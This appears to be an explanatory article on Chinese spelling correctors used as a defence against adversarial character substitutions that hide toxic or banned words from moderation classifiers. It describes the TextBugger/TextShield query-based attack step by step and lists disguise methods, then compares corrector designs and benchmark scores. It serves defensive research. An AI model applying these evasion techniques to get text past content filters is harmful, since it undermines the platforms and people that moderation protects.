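# Chinese spelling correction as a defence against adversarial text

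## Why put a spelling corrector in front of a Chinese text classifier?

A Chinese spelling corrector is a program that replaces wrongly written characters in a Chinese sentence. Developers build correctors mainly to fix accidental typos, which happen when someone picks the wrong suggestion in a typing tool. Researchers have also tried them as a security measure. Websites find posts that break their rules with text classifiers, programs that label writing as, for example, "abusive" or "normal", and people who want those posts to stay up disguise the words that give them away. If a corrector can undo the disguise first, the classifier doesn't have to be designed to handle disguised text.

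Disguised writing is common on the Chinese internet, and not only among spammers. In October 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, began a campaign against irregular language online. Its targets include homophones used as code words, according to Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on ‘unauthorized’ use of language*. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) note in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* that people also respell words to avoid censorship or to show that they belong to a group. A corrector will restore a disguised political remark as readily as a disguised insult.

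### Characters, sounds and shapes

Chinese is written without spaces between words. Most characters stand for one syllable and have a meaning of their own, and many words are two characters long. The Chinese government's current standard list has 8,105 characters, including 3,500 in the tier for frequent use, but Mandarin has only about 1,300 syllables counting tones and a little over 400 without them. In one dictionary of 7,785 characters, 131 share the syllable *yi*. A single spelling in pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin sounds in Latin letters, can therefore stand for dozens of characters. Characters can also look alike because they share parts.

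Somebody who wants to hide the word 赌博 (*dǔbó*, gambling) can write 堵搏. These characters mean "block" and "fight" and do not form a word together, but each sounds exactly like the character it replaces and shares its right-hand part, so a Chinese reader still understands "gambling". Other disguises rely on sound alone. 垃圾 (*lājī*, rubbish) can become 辣鸡 (*làjī*, "spicy chicken"), which looks nothing like it and differs in speech only by the tone of the first syllable.

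A classifier does not hear or see characters as a human reader does. In the usual design, a neural network looks up each character in a table to get a vector, a list of numbers learned from training text. 赌 and 堵 have separate rows in that table, and the lookup itself does not record that they resemble each other. *TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020), a study of defences for Chinese classifiers, gives the example of 体 and 體, the simplified and traditional forms of the character for "body", which mean the same thing but get different vectors. If the posts about gambling in the training data all contained 赌博 ("gambling"), a post with 堵搏 lacks the best clue to its subject. Even one swapped character may be enough to hide the subject.

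A program can spot the English misspelling "idi0t" by lookup because it is in no dictionary. But 堵 and 搏 are both in every Chinese dictionary, and only their combination is wrong. To notice the error, a program has to work out where words begin and end, which Chinese writing does not mark. Li and colleagues give this as the main reason spelling correction is harder in Chinese than in English.

### What the attacker knows and may do

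The TextShield study's threat model, meaning its assumptions about the attacker, is query access. The attacker can submit any text and get back the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to each label, but cannot see the classifier's internals. Given a classifier F and a text x whose true label is y, the attacker wants an altered text x′ for which F(x′) is not y.

Without a further condition this would be trivial, since he could simply delete the insult. The attack that the TextShield study adapted to Chinese comes from an earlier paper by some of the same people, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, and there the condition is explicit. Some measure of similarity S(x, x′) must stay at or above a floor ε, so that the text still means what it meant. The attack itself is simple:

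1. Delete each word in turn and note how far the confidence in the true label falls. The words with the largest falls matter most.
2. For the most important word, try every available disguise and keep the one that lowers the confidence furthest.
3. If the label has changed, stop. If the similarity has dropped below ε, give up. Otherwise go on to the next word.

In the Chinese version, Li and colleagues allowed four changes per text and set ε at 0.75, on posts of about 40 characters. Against undefended classifiers, a successful attack changed about two words and took between 61 and 66 queries. In one of their examples, a post calls a novelist an idiot and his book rubbish, and the classifier rated it toxic with 98.3% confidence. After three small changes, including 垃极 for 垃圾 and a stray letter *t* inside the phrase for "nobody", the classifier rated the post normal with 71.3% confidence.

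There is direct evidence that people still understand such texts in English. In the TextBugger paper, Li and colleagues had 297 online workers label a mix of altered and untouched texts. The workers gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the untouched ones. The Chinese study measured similarity with a model from Baidu, which is a less direct test than asking readers.

Assuming that the attacker can see confidence scores favours the attacker, because an ordinary user of a social network often learns only whether a post stays up. But some commercial services return scores. ParallelDots, one of the companies whose classifiers were attacked in the TextBugger paper, returned a confidence value for each class.

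### Six kinds of change

To run the attack in Chinese, Li and colleagues collected the ways users of Chinese social media already disguise text and sorted them into six kinds.

| Change | What the writer does | Example | Length of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Puts a meaningless character inside a word | 没有 ("there is no") → 没t有 | Grows |
| Pinyin | Writes the sound in Latin letters | 赌博 (gambling) → du bo | Grows |
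| Splitting | Writes the parts of a character as separate characters | 炸弹 (bomb) → 火乍弓单 | Grows |
| Traditional form | Uses the older form of a simplified character | 身体 (body) → 身體 | Stays the same |
| Similar shape | Swaps in a character that looks alike | 赌博 (gambling) → 堵搏 | Stays the same |
| Similar sound | Swaps in a character that sounds alike | 垃圾 (rubbish) → 辣鸡 | Stays the same |

The kinds overlap. For example, 堵搏 matches the original word in both shape and sound. Writers can also combine them. They can put a letter between two substitute characters, or take a pinyin spelling and drop a letter, swap two letters or insert a full stop in the middle.

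Li and colleagues report that more than 98% of the real examples they examined fall into one of the six kinds. They collected posts in which a person had confirmed at least one variant word, so euphemisms and new slang, which don't disguise a written word, would not have counted. Insertion and pinyin were the most frequent kinds. Traditional forms were rare, and they think this is probably because sites already routinely convert them to simplified characters when preparing text.

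The last column of the table matters for the defence because a corrector that can only exchange one character for another has a chance against the bottom three kinds, but cannot remove an inserted letter or join 火 and 乍 back into 炸. These last two disguises, which real users favoured most, are also among those that look least like spelling mistakes.

### Correct first, then classify

Input purification alters an input x to remove an attacker's changes before the text reaches a classifier F. Here a spelling corrector C does this, so the system returns F(C(x)) instead of F(x). In the TextShield study, C is a translation model that picks the most probable output text given the input, but the principle is the same for any corrector.

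To help, the corrector has to meet two conditions. For a disguised text, F(C(x′)) should be the true label y. For an unaltered text, F(C(x)) should equal F(x), which fails if the corrector changes characters that were already right, an error called over-correction. C can meet the first condition without fully restoring the original. In the example of the novelist, the translation model removed the stray *t* and repaired the word for "idiot" but left 垃极 unchanged. F still classified the corrected post as toxic, with 74.2% confidence. Li and colleagues argue from cases like this that one or two repairs are often enough.

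A spelling corrector is appealing largely because it can be put in front of a classifier without changing the classifier. The usual alternative, adversarial training, means retraining the classifier on disguised examples. It requires a supply of those examples, and attackers do not publish theirs. It is also difficult in Chinese because there are so many characters to cover. Li and colleagues count more than 50,000 that could be altered in some way, and they expect a retrained classifier to remain sensitive to changes it has not seen. They present TextShield as needing no retraining. This is true of its correction step, but another part of the system gives the classifier information about each character's shape and sound, and they trained that part together with the classifier.

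Correctors are also already available. Pycorrector is free, Baidu sells another as a service, and the TextShield study tried both as off-the-shelf defences. Sperduti and Moreo call correcting text before classifying it "double-step" and report that industry customarily does this. They are not enthusiastic about it, because correction discards information the classifier could have used, such as a stray *ñ* that suggests a Spanish keyboard. The loss may be greater in moderation, since a person who writes "gambling" as 堵搏 probably has something to hide, and the corrector removes that sign before the classifier sees the text.

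This defence assumes that an adversarial substitution, a character changed on purpose so that people understand the text and a classifier does not, resembles a typo. The assumption has some merit. A typist who enters pinyin and clicks the wrong candidate produces a character with the right sound, and so does an attacker who picks a homophone. Correctors that rely on a confusion set, a list of the characters easily mistaken for each character, would find both kinds of error in the same list. The attacker also has to leave enough context for a human reader to recover the word, and a program can in principle use the same context.

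A typo can land on any word, but an attacker with query access targets the word that decides the label and picks the replacement that does the most damage. The attacker may also disguise the neighbouring words, which removes the context a corrector would need. Sperduti and Moreo describe spelling correction as a tool meant primarily for unintentional errors. They also cite work from 2020 by Nguyen and Grieve on English social media, which found that language models handle deliberate spellings such as "goooood" fairly well, perhaps because people use them consistently. Accidental misspellings are scattered and harder to handle. If disguises are as regular as deliberate spellings, a corrector could learn them, though it would have to learn from disguises rather than typos. The parallel is loose, because people don't write "goooood" to get past a filter.

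### The English precedent

Researchers first tried the idea on English text. In the TextBugger paper, Li and colleagues ran Microsoft Azure's context-aware spelling checker over their altered texts before passing them to the classifiers. Their attack made five kinds of change: adding a space inside a word, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a character with a lookalike or a keyboard neighbour, and replacing a whole word with one close in meaning, such as "silly" for "foolish". On toxic comments, the checker cut the attack success rate, the share of attacked texts that the classifier gets wrong, from 60.1% to 35.6% for Google's Perspective and from 61.8% to 14.8% for an IBM classifier. But it corrected the whole-word substitutions less than 10% of the time, and the paper adds that attackers could use more of them. According to Sperduti and Moreo, Pruthi and colleagues trained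 their own corrector in 2019 and put it in front of a sentiment classifier. One way the corrector could handle an unknown word was to replace it with a word that had no bearing on the classifier's decision.

The weakness only partly applies to Chinese. "Silly" is a correctly spelled word that fits its sentence, so a spelling checker finds no error. 堵 is also a correctly written character, but its meaning, "block", makes no sense in a sentence about placing bets, and a corrector can use that mismatch. It can't do this when the substitute makes sense in context. 辣鸡 means "spicy chicken", so in a one-line comment on a restaurant, nothing in the sentence would show that it stands for another word.

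## How does a Chinese spelling corrector work, and what is it trained on?

Most Chinese spelling correctors learn from pairs of sentences, one with wrong characters and the other with those characters corrected. Hand-corrected pairs are scarce, so developers make many more by adding errors to correct text. A corrector therefore learns from mistakes that people make by accident and mistakes that a program generates.

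### The SIGHAN sentences

Researchers usually test correctors on the SIGHAN benchmarks, the public test sets from spelling-check competitions held in 2013, 2014 and 2015. The sentences come from essays by learners of Chinese, according to Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) in *A Simple yet Effective Training-free Prompt-free Approach to Chinese Spelling Correction*. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2020) report in *Spelling Error Correction with Soft-Masked BERT* that the 1,100 texts in the 2015 set come from the essay section of the Test of Chinese as a Foreign Language and cover few topics. The original texts are in traditional characters, which researchers convert to simplified ones.

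The sets are small. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *SpellGCN*, give these figures:

| Test set | Sentences | Sentences with an error | Wrong characters | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,227 | 74.1 |
| 2014 | 1,062 | 526 | 782 | 50.1 |
| 2015 | 1,100 | 550 | 715 | 30.5 |

A sentence with an error has 1.2 to 1.5 wrong characters on average, so the characters around a mistake are nearly always right. This is less true of attacked posts. The TextShield attack typically changed about two words, which can mean four wrong characters, some of them side by side.

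In most of the errors, the wrong character sounds like the right one. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis that linked about 83% of errors to similar pronunciation and 48% to similar shape. The figures overlap because many pairs, like 堵 and 赌, are alike in both ways. Zhou and colleagues put each error into a single class, checking sound before shape. In a revised version of the 2015 set, they found that about 72% of the wrong characters have the same pinyin as the right one, ignoring tone, and 26% have a similar pinyin. Only about 1% look like the right character without sounding like it. A person disguising a word can choose lookalikes of that kind, but the benchmark barely tests them.

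Another problem with the 2013 set is that its annotators rarely marked confusions among 的, 地 and 得, three very common particles pronounced *de*. A corrector that fixes these errors is therefore penalised, so some researchers delete all changes to these characters before scoring. Zhou and colleagues use versions of all three sets that another team had checked and corrected by hand, which is one reason their scores differ from those in older papers.

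### How researchers score a corrector

Scores count either sentences or characters. In sentence-level scoring, as Zhou and colleagues define it, precision is the share of the sentences changed by the corrector that end up entirely right. Recall is the share of the sentences needing correction that end up entirely right. Character-level scoring asks the same questions about single characters: how many of the changes were right, and how many of the wrong characters the corrector put right. In both cases correction F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

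F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The sentence 少先队员因该为老人让坐 ("Young Pioneers should give up their seats to old people") has two errors. The word for "should" is 应该, not 因该, and the last character should be 座 ("seat"), not 坐 ("sit"). If a corrector changes 因该 to 应该 but leaves 坐, its character-level precision on this sentence is 100%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 67%, but it fails at sentence level.

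The sentence-level rule is stricter than input purification requires, because repairing one word may be enough for the classifier, as in the TextShield example of the novelist. The false positive rate, the share of correct sentences that the corrector alters, is more useful here. It measures over-correction directly, which neither kind of F1 shows clearly. It can't be calculated from the 2013 set, because every sentence there contains an error.

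Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same sentences, because they depend on the scoring program. Cheng and colleagues scored one corrector on the 2015 set with three programs. Its correction F1 was 75.9% with a sentence-level script, 81.3% with the official competition tool and 89.4% with a character-level script. The 75.9% is also inconsistent with the reported precision and recall, which imply 74.8%.

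### Confusion sets and artificial errors

The organisers of the 2013 competition published a confusion set, a list of easily mistaken characters, that covers about 95% of Chinese characters. It sorts the entries into five classes: similar shape, same sound and tone, same sound with a different tone, similar sound with the same tone, and similar sound with a different tone. Other sets come from the mistakes that speech- and character-recognition programs make on known text.

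Rules can also replace the list. Zhou and colleagues treat two characters as having the same sound if they share any reading, ignoring tone, and as having similar sounds if their readings differ by a commonly confused consonant or vowel, such as *j* and *q* or *in* and *ing*. For shape, they average the proportion of parts two characters share and the proportion of digits they share in the four-corner code, an old indexing system based on the strokes at a character's corners. Characters that score above 0.45 count as similar. 机 and 仉 share two of four digits and one of two parts, so they score 0.5. When the team replaced these rules with a published confusion set, sentence-level F1 fell by a further 12 points on official documents and by about 5 on learners' essays, but didn't fall on novels.

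With a confusion set, a developer can turn any correct text into training material. In *Improving Chinese Spelling Check by Character Pronunciation Prediction*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) started from a million Chinese Wikipedia articles to train their corrector, SCOPE. They merged three public confusion sets and kept only pairs in which both characters are common. They then selected 15% of the characters in each paragraph at random, replaced 80% of these with a confusable character and 10% with a random one, and left the rest unchanged. The corrector is then trained to recover the original paragraph.

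Zhang and colleagues used a similar method on 5 million titles from a news app. They replaced 15% of the characters, 80% of them with homophones and 20% with random characters. They chose this split because about 80% of Chinese spelling errors in practice are homophones, which they attribute to pinyin typing tools. On a test set of real news titles, their corrector's sentence-level correction F1 rose from 37.6% after training on 500,000 artificial examples to 55.2% after training on 5 million.

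Artificial text has a much higher error rate than real text. About 13.5% of the characters in a SCOPE paragraph are wrong, compared with about 2.5% in the revised 2015 test set. Developers therefore usually train on artificial text first and then on more realistic text. For the second stage, Li, Wang and colleagues used the hand-corrected SIGHAN training sentences and about 271,000 more with errors from speech- and character-recognition systems.

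Neither recipe inserts a stray letter, splits a character into its parts or writes a word in pinyin. Both also choose the positions of the errors at random, unlike an attacker.

### Context against input

Every corrector has to weigh two things: how well a candidate character fits the sentence, and how likely a writer who meant that character was to produce the one on the page. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Masked Language Modeling for Chinese Spelling Correction*, write this as a product. If x is the input sentence and y is a candidate for position i, then

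P(y | x) ∝ P(y | the other characters) × P(x at position i | y, the other characters)

The first factor is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text. The second is an error model, which describes how right characters turn into wrong ones. If 堵 ("block") appears in a sentence about betting, the language model gives 赌 ("gamble") a much higher probability. The error model allows the change because the characters sound the same. A character that fits the sentence equally well but doesn't resemble 堵 gets a low second factor, so the corrector doesn't choose it.

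Some designs compute the two factors separately, while others use a single neural network that learns both at once, and nobody can tell how much weight it gives each factor.

### Counting sequences: Pycorrector

Pycorrector, the free tool that the TextShield study tried as a defence, keeps them apart in its oldest and simplest mode. Its language model is an n-gram model, which estimates the probability of a character from the few characters before it by counting how often such sequences occur in a large body of text. For the default model, which uses sequences of five,

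P(sentence) ≈ product over i of P(character i | the four characters before it)

The page of an early release, pycorrector's *Chinese Text Error corrector*, describes the procedure. The program:

1. uses the language model to find the places where the text looks improbable;
2. compares possible replacements with the suspect character by pinyin and by the number of strokes that differ;
3. prefers the replacement that gives the sentence the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is per character.

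In the sentence about the Young Pioneers, it flags 因该 as a suspect word and 坐 as a suspect character, and corrects both. It makes mistakes on text that is rare but correct. For example, the newer project page, pycorrector's *Chinese Text Error Corrector*, shows the program changing the personal name 张旗康 to 张启康. Users can prevent this by adding the name to their own confusion list. A platform could add known disguises to the same kind of list, one entry at a time.

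The n-gram model uses only four characters of context. When Zhou and colleagues put the same model into their own corrector in place of a large neural language model, the corrector altered 33.8% of the correct sentences in learners' essays, compared with 8% to 10% for the neural models. It altered 65.8% of the correct sentences in novels.

### Finding the error first: Soft-Masked BERT

Neural correctors can use the whole sentence to correct each character. Most of them build on BERT, a network trained by hiding about 15% of the characters in a text and having it predict them from the characters on both sides. Developers then train it further to output the right character for each position in a faulty sentence. Researchers call this tagging, since every input character gets one output character as its label.

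Zhang and colleagues noticed that such a corrector tends to copy its input. When they marked the wrong characters for it, the corrections improved. So they added a smaller network that reads the sentence in both directions and estimates for each character the probability p that it is wrong. The probability then controls how much of the character reaches BERT:

input to BERT = p × (vector for a blank) + (1 − p) × (vector for the character)

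They call this soft masking. One of their examples is 金子塔, "golden tower", written by mistake for 金字塔, "pyramid". If the detector gave 子 a probability of 0.9 (an illustrative figure), BERT would receive a vector that is nine parts blank and one part 子, and would have to rely mostly on the neighbouring characters. If the probability were 0, 子 would pass through unchanged. The network also adds the original character's vector back in just before choosing the output character, so the input is never lost completely.

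Sentence-level correction F1 was modestly higher than BERT's after the same training, at 66.4% against 64.9% on the SIGHAN set and 55.2% against 53.8% on news titles. Detection is also hard when the wrong character forms a real word. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who digs a tunnel because of a strong 求胜欲, "desire to win". The right word is 求生欲, "desire to survive", but only the story makes that clear.

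### Adding sound and shape: SpellGCN and SCOPE

BERT's vectors capture how people use characters but little about how the characters sound, so its corrections can be fluent but unrelated to the original. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a garbled sentence about a restaurant, 餐厅的换经费产适合约会. The writer meant 环境非常 (*huánjìng fēicháng*), "the setting is very", but wrote four characters that sound almost the same, 换经费产 (*huàn jīng fèi chán*). Plain BERT turned the sentence into one about monthly spending.

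Their corrector, SpellGCN, brings the confusion set into the network. It treats characters as points in two graphs, one for sound and one for shape, and links two characters if the confusion set lists them as a pair. The vector for each character then takes in something from its neighbours:

new vector for c = old vector for c + weighted mix of the vectors of characters linked to c

The network learns the weights, including how much sound and shape each count for a given character. To choose a correction, it compares the vector that BERT computes for a position with these new vectors and picks the character with the closest match. Because characters that sound alike now have similar vectors, it is more likely to pick a homophone of the input. SpellGCN restored the restaurant sentence. On the 2015 set it raised sentence-level F1 from 73.0% to 74.8%, calculated from the published precision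 and recall.

SCOPE teaches pronunciation as a second subject. While the network learns to output the right character, it also learns to output that character's pinyin in three parts, the initial consonant, the rest of the syllable and the tone. With L for the training error, the quantity that training reduces,

L = L(characters) + w × L(pinyin)

The weight w is close to 1 when the wrong and right characters sound alike, and smaller when they don't, because pronunciation then explains less of the mistake. Splitting the syllable helps because 高 (*gāo*) and 告 (*gào*) differ only in tone but would otherwise be treated as completely different. Li, Wang and colleagues use the pinyin part only during training.

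They also run the corrector twice over each sentence. The second round may change only positions at or next to those changed in the first, and if both rounds change the same position, they restore the original character. The second round helps with adjacent errors. For 户秃, a misspelling of 糊涂 ("muddled"), the first round gives 户涂 and the second gives 糊涂. It also undoes some over-corrections. In one sentence, the first round wrongly changed the correct word 隔天 ("the next day") and the second restored it.

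SCOPE reached a sentence-level F1 of 80.7% on the 2015 set. Without the pinyin task it reached 78.4%, and without the second round 78.6%.

### Memorised errors and the rewriting approach of ReLM

These scores depend a lot on errors that appear in both the training and test data. Wu and colleagues counted only 370 different pairs of wrong and right characters in the 2015 test set, and nearly 70% of them also occur in the training data. When they tested the two groups separately, a BERT corrector had an F1 of 64.1% on the pairs from its training and 6.3% on new ones. It had largely learned a list of pairs and neglected the context. After training on a correction of 生硬 ("stiff") to 声音 ("sound"), for example, it made that change in sentences where "stiff" was right.

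The context alone would often have been enough. Wu and colleagues hid the wrong character and had BERT, before any correction training, fill the blank. It scored 45.6% on the new pairs, although the comparison favours it because it was shown where the error was. To make the network keep predicting from context, they hide 20% of the correct characters during correction training. On legal documents, this raised the F1 for new pairs from 10.0% to 65.9%. The result matters for using a corrector against disguised text because attackers can keep inventing new pairs.

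ReLM, the corrector of Liu, Wu and Zhao (2023), in *Chinese Spelling Correction as Rephrasing Language Model*, departs from tagging altogether. The network receives the faulty sentence followed by a separator and a row of blanks, one blank for each character, and fills in all the blanks. For a sentence x of n characters,

P(y at position i | x, n blanks)

The network no longer writes the right character in the same position as the wrong one, so it can't simply look up a stored pair of wrong and right characters. Liu and colleagues call this rephrasing the sentence, but the row of blanks keeps the output exactly as long as the input. Like Wu and colleagues, they also hide some of the correct characters in the input during training.

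After training on about 2,000 legal sentences, ReLM had an F1 of 91.2% on other legal sentences, compared with 39.8% for the same BERT model trained by tagging. The advantage was much smaller on LEMON, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues built from more than 22,000 sentences of everyday writing in seven fields, including novels, contracts and games. Without training on those fields, ReLM averaged 51.2% and the tagging model 45.5%, or 48.9% with Wu's masking.

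### Multiplying two probabilities: Simple-CSC

Zhou and colleagues return to the two separate factors in their corrector, Simple-CSC, and use a large language model for the first. They give it no instructions and do not even show it the faulty sentence. It only supplies the probability of each next piece of text, and a short table of numbers does the rest:

score(y) = P(y according to the language model) × product over i of P(x at i | y at i)

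The table depends only on the relation between the two characters. It gives 0.962 if they are identical, 0.023 if they have the same pinyin, 0.008 if their pinyin is similar, 0.004 if their shape is similar and 0.003 if they are unrelated. The team counted these frequencies in 2,000 sentences of artificial training data, but in practice they penalise unrelated replacements much more heavily than the table would. The corrector needs no further training.

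Consider 小明想去宿州, "Xiaoming wants to go to Suzhou", where 宿州 (*Sùzhōu*) is a city in Anhui province. A far more famous city, 苏州 (*Sūzhōu*), has the same pinyin apart from the tone. After "Xiaoming wants to go to", the language model gave 苏州 a probability of 0.0039 and 宿州 one of 0.000003. The second character is the same in both names, so only the first affects the comparison:

- Keep 宿: 0.000003 × 0.962 ≈ 0.000003
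- Replace it with 苏: 0.0039 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00009

Replacing the character scores about 30 times higher than keeping it, so the corrector wrongly changes Xiaoming's city from 宿州 to 苏州. If an earlier sentence says his parents live in Anhui, that might raise the probability of 宿州 to 0.002 and lower that of 苏州 to 0.001 (both figures are illustrative). Keeping the character then scores about 0.0019 and replacing it about 0.00002, so the corrector leaves the input unchanged.

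Zhou and colleagues added two adjustments. The first is a bonus for longer pieces of text, because large language models work with whole words as well as single characters and the search otherwise dropped the words too early. The second, the faithfulness reward, gives the similarity table more weight, up to double, when the language model is uncertain about what comes next. Keeping the original 宿州 would take about 1.9 times the normal weight, so the adjustment keeps it only if the model is almost completely uncertain. With a version of the Baichuan2 model on the revised 2015 test set, the two adjustments raised sentence-level F1 from 18.0% to 59.9% and cut the share of correct sentences that the corrector altered from 52.9% to 8.1%.

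Extra text can also change which correction the method chooses. One medical question contained 未挨前兆, roughly "without being near any prior warnings", where the writer meant 胃癌前兆, "early symptoms of stomach cancer". The method found the right correction when the words "A patient asks:" were added in front.

### Two properties that matter for disguised text

All of these neural designs replace one character with one character. A tagging model gives each position one label, ReLM fills one blank per character, and Simple-CSC uses a table to compare characters position by position. Simple-CSC also leaves non-Chinese characters unchanged. These designs therefore cannot correct inserted letters, pinyin spellings or split characters. More training on ordinary typos will not change that, because the limit comes from the form of the output.

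Newer tools handle more kinds of error. In October 2024 the Pycorrector project released correctors based on the Qwen2.5 language models that also fix missing characters, extra characters and wrong word order. *A Training-free LLM-based Approach to General Chinese Character Error Correction* (2025) extends the training-free approach from spelling errors to character errors in general. A corrector that can delete characters could in principle remove an inserted letter.

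The other property is the balance between context and input. If the input counts for too little, the corrector changes text that was already correct. When Zhou and colleagues let the language model choose freely among characters that resembled the input, with no penalty for changing it, the model altered 90% of the correct sentences in the revised 2015 set, mostly because it favoured common characters over rare ones. A corrector that gives the input too much weight copies its mistakes.

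Developers set this balance for typos, which are rare. About 96% of the characters in Zhou's counts were already right, so the table favours leaving characters unchanged. Someone disguising a word may choose a character that no typing tool would offer. The similarity rules miss even some accidental errors. Between 6% and 11% of the faulty sentences in each field of LEMON contain at least one error that fits none of Zhou's similarity classes. To repair these errors, the corrector would have to use its heavily penalised class of unrelated characters.

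### Where the task stands

High SIGHAN scores do not carry over to other kinds of text. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, ReaLiSe, a strong corrector trained on SIGHAN data, had a sentence-level F1 of 69.3% on the revised SIGHAN sets, 41.4% on social media posts and 17.8% on patients' medical questions. Simple-CSC with a 13-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model scored 59.1%, 63.2% and 66.0% on the same three. A corrector trained on hand-corrected data from the same field as the test text still did better, with 74.4% on the social media posts and 80.9% on the medical questions.

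The Pycorrector project's comparison follows a similar pattern. Its BERT-based corrector scored 83% on the 2015 set and 16% on legal text, while its largest Qwen2.5 corrector scored 49% on the 2015 set and 98% on legal text. The 98% may partly reflect training on similar material, as the developers say they tuned these models on existing correction datasets. The Qwen2.5 corrector was also slower, handling 3 requests a second on the project's hardware compared with 224 for the BERT-based one. Zhou and colleagues measured 14 milliseconds a sentence for ReLM and about a second and a half for Simple-CSC, which would be slow for a site that checks every post.

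Social media is the closest of these collections to the text a moderation filter handles, and over-correction is still common on it. ReLM altered 29.3% of the correct posts in Zhou's test, a BERT corrector 25.7% and Simple-CSC 16.5%. Many of those changes may not affect a classifier, since swapping one particle for another rarely turns a polite post into an abusive one. But a filter that corrected every post first would be classifying altered versions of many correct posts.

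## Do ordinary correctors undo deliberate substitutions as well as typos?

Ordinary correctors undo far fewer deliberate substitutions than typos. SCOPE, a BERT-based corrector that also learns pronunciation, scored a sentence-level correction F1 of 70% to 84% on the typos in the SIGHAN benchmarks. It scored 6% on social media posts with cloaked words, which are forbidden or toxic words disguised by deliberate substitution. The two tests also differ in other ways. The score of Simple-CSC, which pairs a large language model with a table of character similarities, drops much less.

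### Typos in learners' essays

In the SCOPE paper, Li and colleagues report these sentence-level results:

| Test set | Detection F1 | Correction precision | Correction recall | Correction F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 85.4% | 86.3% | 82.4% | 84.3% |
| 2014 | 71.6% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 70.1% |
| 2015 | 82.7% | 79.2% | 82.3% | 80.7% |

Detection F1 gives credit for changing all the wrong characters in a sentence and no others, whatever the replacements are. Correction F1 also requires the right replacements. SCOPE's two scores differ by only one or two points, so when it finds every typo in a sentence, it nearly always corrects them too. The 2013 figures exclude all changes to the three *de* particles, a step that Li and colleagues describe as extremely useful on that set.

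Other work suggests that finding errors is a large part of the difficulty. Li, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Correct Like Humans*, trained SCOPE to locate and classify errors before correcting them, which raised its correction F1 on the three sets to 85.3%, 70.7% and 81.3%. When they gave this version the true position of every error in the 2015 set, its F1 rose from 81.3% to 87.7%. Training on the SIGHAN essays exposes a corrector to few insults and little internet slang.

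### The same correctors on cloaked words

*Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method, C2TU, with SCOPE and Simple-CSC on two collections of Chinese posts. C2TU looks for text that sounds like an entry in a list of toxic words and uses a language model to decide whether to restore the entry.

Ma and colleagues tested on two collections in which listed words had been replaced with characters that sound similar, using JioNLP, a Chinese text-processing library. The developers of the first, ToxiCloakCN, started from ToxiCN, a set of social media posts with a list of toxic words, and replaced words on that list. They also made a version with emoji, which Ma and colleagues left out of their main results. The second collection is COLDataset, whose developers had gathered posts about race, gender and region by searching for keywords. Ma and colleagues used those keywords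 as the list and made the replacements themselves. The tests used 4,586 texts from ToxiCloakCN and 10,415 from COLDataset.

These are the sentence-level correction scores on ToxiCloakCN:

| System | How it works | Correction F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | BERT-based corrector trained on typos | 6.33% |
| SCOPE, fine-tuned | The same corrector after more training on toxic posts | 26.99% |
| Simple-CSC | Language model combined with a table of character similarities | 41.28% |
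| GPT-4o | Large language model following a written instruction | 15.98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Large language model following a written instruction | 20.21% |
| C2TU | Method built for cloaked words | 70.01% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were instructed to correct disguised characters in sensitive text, keep the output the same length as the input, and add nothing else.

C2TU had an advantage over the others because its lists of toxic words already contained the possible answers. Its list for ToxiCloakCN is a cleaned version of the list that supplied the words to disguise, and its list for COLDataset is the same set of keywords that JioNLP disguised.

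The next table compares three of the systems more fully. Each cell shows F1 and then accuracy, both in per cent. Accuracy is the share of all sentences or characters that a system handled correctly, including those it rightly left alone.

| Collection and task | Simple-CSC | DeepSeek-V3 | C2TU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiCloakCN, sentences, detection | 47.81 / 66.38 | 28.66 / 46.36 | 74.67 / 83.60 |
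| ToxiCloakCN, sentences, correction | 41.28 / 63.58 | 20.21 / 41.04 | 70.01 / 81.36 |
| ToxiCloakCN, characters, detection | 50.18 / 98.13 | 17.15 / 83.46 | 78.56 / 99.02 |
| ToxiCloakCN, characters, correction | 43.77 / 97.97 | 8.56 / 82.57 | 75.04 / 98.89 |
| COLDataset, sentences, detection | 59.60 / 53.85 | 40.89 / 40.59 | 90.52 / 88.37 |
| COLDataset, sentences, correction | 57.36 / 51.99 | 31.99 / 32.26 | 88.54 / 86.55 |
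| COLDataset, characters, detection | 71.60 / 97.15 | 40.15 / 85.67 | 93.73 / 99.25 |
| COLDataset, characters, correction | 69.28 / 96.97 | 26.84 / 83.82 | 93.30 / 99.20 |

Simple-CSC's accuracy figures on ToxiCloakCN are easy to misread, because a program that changed nothing would score almost as well. Only about 2.6% of the characters are cloaked, so that program would have a character accuracy of about 97.4%, against Simple-CSC's 97.97%. C2TU's scores imply that at least 59% of the sentences contain no cloak, so the same program would have a sentence accuracy of 59% or more, against Simple-CSC's 63.58%.

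According to estimates based on the published figures, Simple-CSC changed about 36% of the cloaked characters in ToxiCloakCN and restored about 30% to the original. It failed mainly by leaving cloaked characters unchanged, and it altered only about one in 450 of the characters that were already correct. On COLDataset, it restored about 54% of the cloaked characters.

DeepSeek-V3 restored a similar share of the cloaked characters in ToxiCloakCN, 31%, but by the same calculation it also changed about 16% of the characters that were already correct. The 16% figure may be too high, because if a model drops a character early in a sentence, every later character moves one place to the left, and a comparison by position would count most of them as errors. Ma and colleagues count any output of the wrong length as a sentence-level failure, but they do not explain how they paired characters in such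 cases.

SCOPE also had low character accuracy, which implies that it wrongly changed a lot of correct text. The appendix on metrics does not explain why. Over-correction is a plausible cause, because Li and colleagues note in the SCOPE paper that BERT-based correctors tend to replace valid expressions with more common ones. Slang would give such a corrector many chances to do this, but Ma and colleagues do not list SCOPE's changes.

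### When the reference text is itself disguised

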